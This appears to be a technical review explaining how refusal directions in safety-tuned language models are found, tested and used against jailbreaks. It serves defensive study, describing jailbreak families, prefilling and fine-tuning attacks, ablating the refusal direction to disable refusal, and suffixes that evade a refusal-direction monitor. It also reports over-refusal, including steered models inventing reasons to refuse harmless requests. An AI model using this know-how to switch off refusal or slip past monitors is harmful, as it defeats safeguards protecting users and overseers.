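# Refusal directions as a built-in defence against jailbreaks in aligned language models

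## Refusal, jailbreaks and the residual stream

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Before releasing a model as an assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions and to decline requests that could do harm. A model trained this way is called safety-tuned, or aligned. A jailbreak is an input written to make such a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. One defence against jailbreaks is to filter the text going into and coming out of the model. Another uses the numbers the model computes while processing a request. In a safety-tuned model, these numbers differ in a regular way between harmful and harmless requests, and some of the differences cause refusal. If those differences persist during a jailbreak, the model may already contain most of a defence, and researchers then need to find out how much work it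 takes to use it.

### What safety tuning adds

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, a goal that does not favour refusing. Safety tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual training data as a mix of ordinary instructions with answers and harmful prompts with refusals. When refusals make up about 5% of the data, a model often answers about 95% of harmful prompts safely. Developers typically add preference training, which shifts the model towards answers that raters prefer.

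Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested pretrained and safety-tuned versions of two models on 330 harmful instructions. Pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the tuned version in none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. When the researchers forced the pretrained models to begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. The tuned and pretrained models' predictions also differed most at the first few words of harmful answers. On this account, safety tuning mostly teaches a model how to begin a refusal, which the model then completes using its general language ability.

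The pretrained models in *SafeEvo* (2026) already refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries before safety tuning. *SafeEvo* traced those refusals to small circuits holding under 1% of the parameters, and disabling the circuits reduced the refusals to zero. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three tuning methods on three models and found that training on written-out safety reasoning produced a distinct internal computation of refusal in all three models. A finding about the mechanism of refusal may therefore hold for some safety-tuned models but not others.

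### One request through a transformer

Qi and colleagues use the example of a request for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a list of numbers called its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each with two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the list for "house" comes to reflect "breaking into". A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately.

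Neither part overwrites what it finds. Each computes a list of the same length and adds it to the token's existing list, which makes the list a running sum. For a token $t_i$ in a model with $L$ layers, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the final state is

$$x_i = \text{Embed}(t_i) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of attention and of the MLP at layer $l$. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and anything one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The channel is wide, from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the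 last layer the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "breaking" cannot reflect a later word such as "house". The last token of the user's instruction is the first position where the activation can reflect the whole request. Chat software wraps each message in a fixed template, which adds a few more tokens between the instruction and the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, perhaps a line break, and a label that introduces the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the last of these template tokens.

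The two positions have access to the same request but play different roles. In their post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that they became interested in the pair because deleting the template tokens after the instruction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that safety decisions in various aligned models rely heavily on the template region, and they link that reliance to the success of jailbreaks. A decision that forms in so few tokens is easier for researchers to locate, and perhaps for attackers too.

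### Directions, projections and cosines

An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A direction is a vector $v$ in that space, here of length one, along which some property varies. To move an activation $x$ along it by an amount $\alpha$ is simple addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The refusal direction makes a model refuse when added to its activations, and researchers usually extract it at the template tokens. The harmfulness direction, usually extracted at the last token of the instruction, tracks whether the model internally represents a request as harmful.

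A projection measures how far an activation already extends along a direction, and so turns a long list of numbers into a single score:

$$p = x \cdot v = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k v_k$$

Cosine similarity divides out the length of the activation and keeps only the angle:

$$\cos(x, v) = \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). With $x = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the projection of $x$ onto $v$ is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Doubling $x$ doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. The cosine can also compare two directions with each other. When the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles, an input can score high on one and low on the other, and some jailbreaks appear to exploit this gap.

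A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that probes show what information is available in an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Projections have the same limit. Steering is the stronger test because researchers change the activation and observe what the model then does.

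### Jailbreaks and attackers

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as transforming a request the model would refuse into another prompt. The attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request, whatever the new prompt looks like. Five types of jailbreak recur in research on refusal directions.

- Persona framing tells the model to play a character without rules.
- Persuasive rewriting recasts the request as a reasonable one, often with a second language model doing the rewriting.
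- Obfuscation in code disguises the request as a programming task.
- An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish to a reader, that an automated search has found to make compliance more likely.
- Supplying the opening of the reply, also called prefilling, starts the model's answer with compliant words.

An attack's success depends heavily on the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares several attacks on 159 harmful requests. When asked directly, Llama-2 7B complied with none of the requests and Qwen 7B with 7%. Having an attacking model rewrite the requests raised compliance to 7.5% and 58% respectively, and adding a suffix optimised for each request raised it to 34.5% and 79.5%. Prefilling exploits the weakness that Qi and colleagues identified, because it skips the opening words of the response, where safety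 tuning has most of its effect. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that prefilling 25 tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%.

An attacker's options depend first on access. Someone who can only write prompts can read the replies and revise the prompts, but has no access to the model's internals. Someone who has the weights, the numbers set by training, can also compute gradients, edit the weights and manipulate activations during a run (*Addition by Subtraction*, 2026). Qi and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Code that monitors activations can't stop an attacker who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. Defences built on refusal or harmfulness directions therefore mostly target people who can only write prompts.

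Attacks do not always divide cleanly by the access they require. An attacker can optimise a suffix on one model's weights and then send it to another model as plain text. Prefilling requires the attacker to write the start of the reply, which anyone running an open model can do and some commercial interfaces have also allowed. Whatever the attacker's access, knowledge of the defence also matters, because a defence that stops published jailbreaks may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with that defence in mind.

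### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a tester sends a model four jailbreaks and five harmless prompts. A detector reads the model's activations and gives each prompt a score, where a higher score means the prompt is more suspicious.

| Prompt | Detector score | What the unaided model does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak A | 9 | refuses |
| Jailbreak B | 7 | gives a harmful answer |
| Jailbreak C | 6 | refuses |
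| Jailbreak D | 3 | gives a harmful answer |
| Harmless E | 8 | answers |
| Harmless F | 4 | refuses |
| Harmless G | 2 | answers |
| Harmless H | 1 | answers |
| Harmless I | 0 | answers |

The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, here two of four, or 50%. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, here one of five, or 20%. If the detector blocks every prompt scoring above 5, it catches A, B and C but also flags E. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is therefore 20%. The attack success rate falls to 25%, because only D gets through. Over-refusal doubles to 40%, because the user who sent E now gets no answer either.

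AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. In the example, the jailbreak scores higher in 16 of the 20 such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. But if the operator tolerates no false positives and raises the threshold to 8, the detector catches only A, which the model would have refused anyway. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, describe a real detector with the same problem. It had an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of suffix attacks on Llama-3-8B, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, it caught only 0.2% of those attacks.

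The other measures also have weaknesses. An attack success rate is only as reliable as the judge, usually another model, that classifies answers as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that a standard benchmark had counted as harmful, and only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. Measured over-refusal depends on which harmless prompts are used. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B refused none of a set of school mathematics problems but 14% of XSTest, a set that includes safe questions worded to sound dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such refusals to wording cues that models learn from the harmful examples in safety tuning.

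### Four meanings of "built-in defence"

Researchers who say that a model can defend itself may mean different things. The simplest is that the model refuses without outside help. Alternatively, outside code can read the model's activations and use them to decide whether to block a request or stop a reply. Outside code can also alter the activations to steer the model towards refusal. Finally, developers can change the weights so that the model refuses more reliably when it runs alone.

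| Arrangement | Labelled examples | Threshold | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaided model refuses | none beyond safety tuning | no | none beyond safety tuning |
| Outside code reads activations | yes | yes | only if it uses a probe |
| Outside code alters activations | yes, to find the direction | if it steers only some requests | usually none |
| Developers change the weights | yes | not while the model runs | yes |

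Methods described as working "without further training" thus have different requirements. Averaging activations over a few hundred labelled prompts involves no training, but someone still has to decide which prompts are harmful. Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on about 30,000 labelled conversations, though they left the model's weights unchanged. Another of their defences needs neither labels nor a probe. At intervals during the reply, outside code inserts the template tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, lets the model write up to 20 tokens, and ends the reply if they contain a refusal. This defence falls somewhere between reading the model's state and altering it, and it works better when the original safety tuning was better.

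Researchers hold three views of this defence. The first, which Zhao and colleagues' work supports, is that the defence already exists and only needs to be read from the model's activations, which often mark a request as harmful even when the model complies. The second is that recognising harm does not reliably produce refusal until training links the two, as Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *HARC*. The third is that some way around refusal always remains. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that small changes to an input can move a model from refusing to answering while the request stays harmful, and that blocking every such change competes with keeping the model useful.

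## How a refusal direction is found and tested

The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who extracted one from each of 13 safety-tuned open models. Most later work either reuses their method or disputes their findings.

### From 256 prompts to one vector

The method starts with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful ones from three public collections of safety-test prompts and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions such as describing two benefits of going to college. They set aside another 32 of each kind for validation and used separate prompts for the final tests.

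They ran the model on every training prompt and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at each template token that follows the instruction. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts and, separately, over the harmless ones:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

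Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

A prompt's activation reflects its topic, length and phrasing as well as whether it is harmful. Averaging over 128 prompts cancels much of that variation and leaves whatever differs consistently between the two sets. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages.

This step produces one candidate vector for every pair of layer and token. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which makes 160 candidates. To compare them quickly, Arditi and colleagues needed a measure of refusal that didn't require the model to write a full answer. Each model family opens its refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" for Llama-3 and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" for Qwen. They therefore added up the probability $P$ that the model gives to those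 opening tokens and took the log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The metric is above zero when the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal.

A candidate direction had to pass three checks. First, adding it had to push the average metric on harmless validation prompts above zero. Second, it had to be specific enough to refusal that interfering with it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Third, it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction close to the output may represent little more than the word "I", and controlling it would only control the wording of a refusal. The researchers kept the passing candidate with the strongest control over refusals of harmful prompts. The whole search took about an hour for the largest models.

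The selected vector came from different token positions and layers in different models. In nine of the 13 it came from the last template token, but in both Llama-3 models it came from the marker that ends the user's turn. Most of the chosen layers were near the middle of the model, though they ranged from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Adding the vector raised the average metric on harmless validation prompts to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, where a refusal was barely more likely than not.

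The averages can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with harm. The harmful training prompts cover topics such as break-ins and phishing, while the harmless ones cover topics such as grammar exercises and speeches. Averaging cancels variation within each set but keeps any difference in topic between the sets. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a related comparison, between prompts that Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer for lack of knowledge and prompts that it answered wrongly. The raw difference in means picked up the topic of the questions and how current their subject was, whereas a trained probe mostly captured the hedging words that open a reply. The paper does not test whether these "I don't know" refusals share a direction with safety refusals.

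The validation step helps rule out a vector that captures only topic, since such a vector would be unlikely to make a model refuse. But it can't show whether the vector represents harm or refusal, because the models refused the harmful prompts and the difference in means therefore mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and they describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction. Zhao and colleagues later separated harm from refusal by also reading activations at the end of the instruction.

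### A worked example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is

$$r = (4, 5) - (1, 1) = (3, 4)$$

The difference between the harmful and harmless averages, $(3, 4)$, has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average projects to $4 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 6.4$ and the harmless average to $1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.4$. A simple detector could put its threshold halfway between these projections, at 3.9.

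Now suppose that a disguised harmful request produces the activation (2, 3). It projects to $2 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.6$, just below the threshold, so the detector lets it through. Steering towards refusal adds the whole vector to the activation:

$$x' = x + r = (2, 3) + (3, 4) = (5, 7)$$

The new activation projects to 8.6, well above the harmful average.

| Activation | Projection before | Projection after adding $r$ |
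|---|---|---|
| Average harmful prompt | 6.4 | 11.4 |
| Disguised harmful request | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Average harmless prompt | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Adding $r$ raises every projection by 5, the length of $r$, and moves the average harmless prompt exactly to where the average harmful prompt was before. Adding $r$ would therefore probably make the model refuse ordinary requests as well as the disguised one, so a defence based on steering needs a rule for when to add it.

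### What happens when researchers add the direction

Arditi and colleagues used this side effect as their test. If the vector controls refusal, adding it should make a model refuse requests it would normally answer. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Some had learned to refuse through fine-tuning on examples and others through preference training. The researchers gave each model 100 harmless Alpaca instructions while adding its vector at every token position, at the layer the vector came from. Models that normally answered such instructions now refused them.

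The refusals included reasons. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous and "should not be attempted without proper guidance". It called a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of safety tuning: the vector starts the refusal, and the model then makes up a justification to suit the topic.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 100 harmless prompts in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 2% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, and from 3% to 68% in the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B.

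Both teams counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This works reasonably well for models that refuse in set phrases, but it can miss refusals worded differently. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared phrase matching with human labels on 50 answers from a model that reasons in writing before it replies. Phrase matching identified 36% of the refusals, while a separate safety classifier identified 84%.

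Arditi and colleagues also found that removing the direction largely disables refusal while leaving most of a model's other abilities intact. An attacker can therefore turn off refusal by suppressing the same direction that a defender can use to trigger it.

Even an attacker who can only write prompts may be able to suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. With no suffix, or with a random suffix of the same length, the final activations had a large component along the refusal direction. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless prompts. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix, so they no longer passed on the instruction's content.

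In this case, a detector that measured only the refusal direction would have missed the prompts it was meant to catch. The evidence covers one suffix and one small model, and the researchers say it doesn't fully explain how such suffixes work. But it shows why a defence may need a signal that comes before the decision to refuse.

### One direction or several

The experiments by Arditi and colleagues show that one direction is enough to control refusal in the models they tested, but other directions might also work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for them by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a random vector until it controlled refusal, penalising vectors that disturbed the model's normal answers to harmless prompts.

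They found whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in which no coefficient is negative, apart from the zero vector:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. It contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example, as well as (0.8, 0.6) and infinitely many others. The coefficients can't be negative because a negative one could push the model away from refusal instead of towards it.

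Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). But the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, so five is more a limit of the search than a count of separate mechanisms.

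Two directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues tested a direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that removing either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this test, though those found later in the search were generally weaker. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, which suggests they contribute to refusal in different ways.

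A search this flexible might find directions that change refusal when researchers intervene on them but that no prompt affects. To check, the team optimised prompt suffixes against one of the independent directions. The suffixes greatly reduced its presence in the activations, and 36% of the resulting jailbreaks succeeded. Prompts can therefore affect at least one direction other than the difference in means, and a monitor that tracks only the difference in means could miss such prompts. Because the search optimised every direction towards the same sample answers and refusals, it may have overlooked mechanisms that produce different ones.

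Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used the difference in means to find a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These covered requests that involved crime, hate speech or professional advice, as well as requests that were incomplete, that the model had no means of fulfilling, or that treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals clustered together, apart from those for refusals over missing information or abilities.

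Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 prompts that deserved refusal and 100 that did not, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to 92–100% for the first group and 93–100% for the second. Directions are hard to compare at such high strengths, because a model that refuses everything looks the same whichever direction was added. But Joad and colleagues also varied the strength and found that refusals of both groups rose together for every direction, though more gradually for some.

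The style of the refusal did change. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. All 11 kinds of refusal drew on a small shared core of features, and each added others specific to its style or subject. On this account, the directions differ because they mix the features differently, but they all act on the same core.

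The shared core didn't account for every refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. Researchers can therefore control most safety refusals in these models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, with a single direction, but that direction doesn't explain everything that happens inside a model when it refuses.

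Refusal may also seem simpler than it is because of where researchers measure it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively fill at the template token where the model commits to a reply. The activations filled between 9 and 15 dimensions in four models, although the residual stream has thousands. At tokens within the instruction, they filled more than 33 in the three models compared. Directions extracted at the template token therefore have little room to differ.

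Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found refusal directions in four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These directions controlled refusal less reliably than those in ordinary chat models. In the models trained to imitate a stronger one, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused.

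Yang and colleagues measured the two influences separately in one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering against the refusal direction reversed 39% of the refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when there was no reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. With the steering switched off, the new reasoning alone still reversed 48%. In this model, both the activations and the written reasoning affect whether it refuses, and either can partly preserve the refusal when the other has been altered. A defender who monitors only the template tokens after the request would miss what the model writes next.

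### Where the direction comes from

Evidence is mixed on whether pretraining or safety tuning creates the refusal direction. If pretraining creates it, safety tuning only has to connect it to behaviour; otherwise, the direction depends on how developers trained the particular model.

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and compared it with activations in the corresponding base models, which had gone through pretraining only. In both the base and chat models, activations had high cosine similarity with the direction on 128 harmful instructions and low similarity on 128 harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the representation exists before safety tuning, which then repurposes it for refusal.

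Du and colleagues instead extracted a direction from the base model and tested whether it worked after further training. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned models. The table shows how often tuned models refused 100 harmless prompts when the researchers added each direction.

| Tuned model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
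|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction mostly failed in the fully trained models. The supervised version of Llama is an exception that Du and colleagues could not fully explain. Under the base direction, it refused more often than the base model did (85% versus 59%), so it may simply have been easy to push into refusing. They suggest that later preference training reduced this tendency in the Instruct model.

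As a control, Du and colleagues also extracted a truthfulness direction, which separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. That direction barely changed with training, and the base model's version steered the tuned models about as well as their own directions did. This strengthens the finding that the refusal direction mostly did not survive later training, because it shows that a pretrained direction can.

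The two teams' findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the teams tested different things. Arditi and colleagues tested whether harmful and harmless prompts separate along the chat model's direction in the base model. Two groups of points can separate along many directions at once. Suppose the chat model's unit vector is (0.6, 0.8), as in the worked example, and the base model's average for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones is (10, −5.5). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.14, but harmful prompts in the base model still score on average $10 \times 0.6 - 5.5 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ higher along the chat direction than harmless ones. Adding the base vector to the chat model would move an activation by more than 11 units, but by only 1.6 towards refusal.

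This explanation is incomplete. A low cosine would normally predict weaker separation in base models than in chat models, but Arditi and colleagues found it about as strong in both. However, they only measured activations, which showed that base models distinguish the prompts but not which vectors cause refusal. Du and colleagues showed that in their test.

Pretraining produced a weak precursor of the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.155 (an angle of about 81 degrees) between the base model's nearest equivalent of a refusal direction and the final model's refusal direction. Two random directions in the same space would have a cosine of about 0.012, and a stricter baseline that accounted for the shape of the activations reached 0.070 at its 95th percentile.

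Across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor stabilised without developing into the final refusal direction, and the cosine similarity between the two stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Noise doesn't explain the low similarity, since directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. By contrast, the model's representation of moral content had formed almost completely by the end of pretraining, and safety tuning rotated it by only about 40 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal is "a fresh post-training construction", though the checkpoint evidence comes from a single model.

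Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, reached a similar result in the smaller OLMo-2 1B. The base model had no working refusal direction, but it had one after supervised fine-tuning. Labunets also proposes that training concentrates refusal in so few directions because the sample refusals tend to begin with the same words.

Suppose that the correct first token of a refusal is $r$, for example the "I" of "I'm sorry". During training, the loss on that token is $-\log p(r)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted distribution over next tokens. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the final activation $h$ into scores for each token, and let $w_r$ be its column for the token $r$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

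$$g = Wp - w_r$$

A small step against the gradient, of size $\gamma$, changes the activation to

$$h' = h + \gamma\,(w_r - Wp)$$

The step moves the activation towards the vector for the refusal word and away from the average of the words the model currently predicts. If every sample refusal starts with the same token, then $w_r$ is the same in every example, and thousands of prompts about unrelated harms all push in a similar direction. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a matrix's size. For the matrix of target first tokens, it has a simple form:

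$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of the most common first token}}$$

If every refusal opens with the same token, the stable rank is 1. With four equally common openings, it is 4.

The derivation is a simplification, because training affects activations only by changing the weights. Labunets therefore measured how these weight updates change activations in OLMo-2 1B and found that these changes partly matched the refusal direction. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied refusal openings were associated with changes spread over more dimensions and with refusals that were harder to remove. The single direction may thus be partly a side effect of repetitive training data, which developers could change.

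Pretraining seems to teach a model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and even gives it some tendency to refuse, since the base Llama model tested by Du and colleagues refused 21% of harmful prompts. Later training appears to build most of the direction that reliably controls refusal, so a defender would therefore extract the direction from a tuned model rather than from its base. The tuned model need not be the final version, since the direction from the supervised Llama model made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless prompts, almost as many as the Instruct model's own direction did.

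## The view that models recognise harm even when they comply

When a safety-tuned model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The second case is better for a defender, because the model already contains the information a defence needs. The refusal direction can't show which case applies, because it mixes harm with refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful prompts that models answer and harmless prompts that they refuse.

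### Sorting prompts by harm and by refusal

They divided plain instructions, none of them jailbreaks, into four groups.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | reference group | test group |
| Harmless instruction | test group | reference group |

The two reference groups were harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations within each reference group and checked which average the test groups lay closer to. A harmful instruction that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations group by harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they group by behaviour.

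Both test groups clustered with the reference group that matched their harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but with the group that matched the model's behaviour at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template. Only at the last token of the instruction did both test groups cluster by harmfulness in every model.

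They turned these distances into two scores, which they call beliefs. The harmfulness belief compares a prompt's activation $h_l$ at the last instruction token with the averages for harmful and harmless instructions, using cosine similarity, and averages the difference over a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

$$B_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}}\left[\cos\left(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmful}}\right) - \cos\left(h_l, \mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\right)\right]$$

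The refusal belief is calculated in the same way, but from the last template token and the averages for refused and accepted instructions. Suppose a single layer has two numbers per token, the harmful and refused averages are both (0, 1), and the harmless and accepted averages are both (1, 0). A prompt with the activation (3, 4) at the end of the instruction has a harmfulness belief of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If its activation at the end of the template is (4, 3), its refusal belief is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The model then "believes" that the prompt is harmful but not that it should refuse, where "belief" means only that the activation lies closer to one average than to the other.

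As in this example, the refusal beliefs of many jailbreak prompts were negative overall, while the harmfulness beliefs of some remained large. Zhao and colleagues concluded that some jailbreaks suppress refusal without reversing the model's internal judgement of harm. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness score.

To label behaviour for the instruction-token analysis, Zhao and colleagues ran the models without the template tokens after the instruction, which sharply reduces refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that most of the lost refusals became incoherent text rather than compliance. For Llama-3-8B, the group of "accepted" harmful prompts grew from 39 to 226, but the share that the model really complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Many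 of the prompts in that test group therefore didn't show a model recognising harm and complying anyway.

The main finding survived a stricter test. Mishra and colleagues kept the full template, used 1,048 prompts and 15 models, and looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For each model in a pair, they calculated how well its internal score picked out the prompts it had refused, as an AUROC. If the scores reflect only the prompt, both models rank the prompts in the same order. Because one model's refusals are the other's answers, an AUROC of 0.7 for model A then means 0.3 for model B, and the two add up to 1. Any excess over 1 shows that the scores follow each model's own decisions:

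$$\Pi = \text{AUROC}_A + \text{AUROC}_B - 1$$

Across 78 pairs of models, the median excess was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. It was 0.45 for the probability that the model begins its reply with a refusal word, which is close to a direct measure of its decision. The score at the instruction token is therefore mostly, but not completely, independent of the decision. In six of the 15 models, that score still partly separated the harmless prompts the model refused from those it answered, even after the researchers accounted for how often other models refused the same prompts.

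A layer-by-layer reading also indicated where the decision to refuse or comply forms. In the first 40% of the layers, the last template token was as independent of the decision as the instruction token. Its link to the decision appeared at around 40% to 50% of the model's depth and grew stronger towards the output.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The way activations group doesn't show how a model uses them. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that their result at the template token could also arise if activations there still grouped by harm but the model had misjudged the prompts in the test groups. They had to change the activations to rule this out.

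The harmfulness direction was computed as a difference in means at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so testing for refusal alone couldn't distinguish them.

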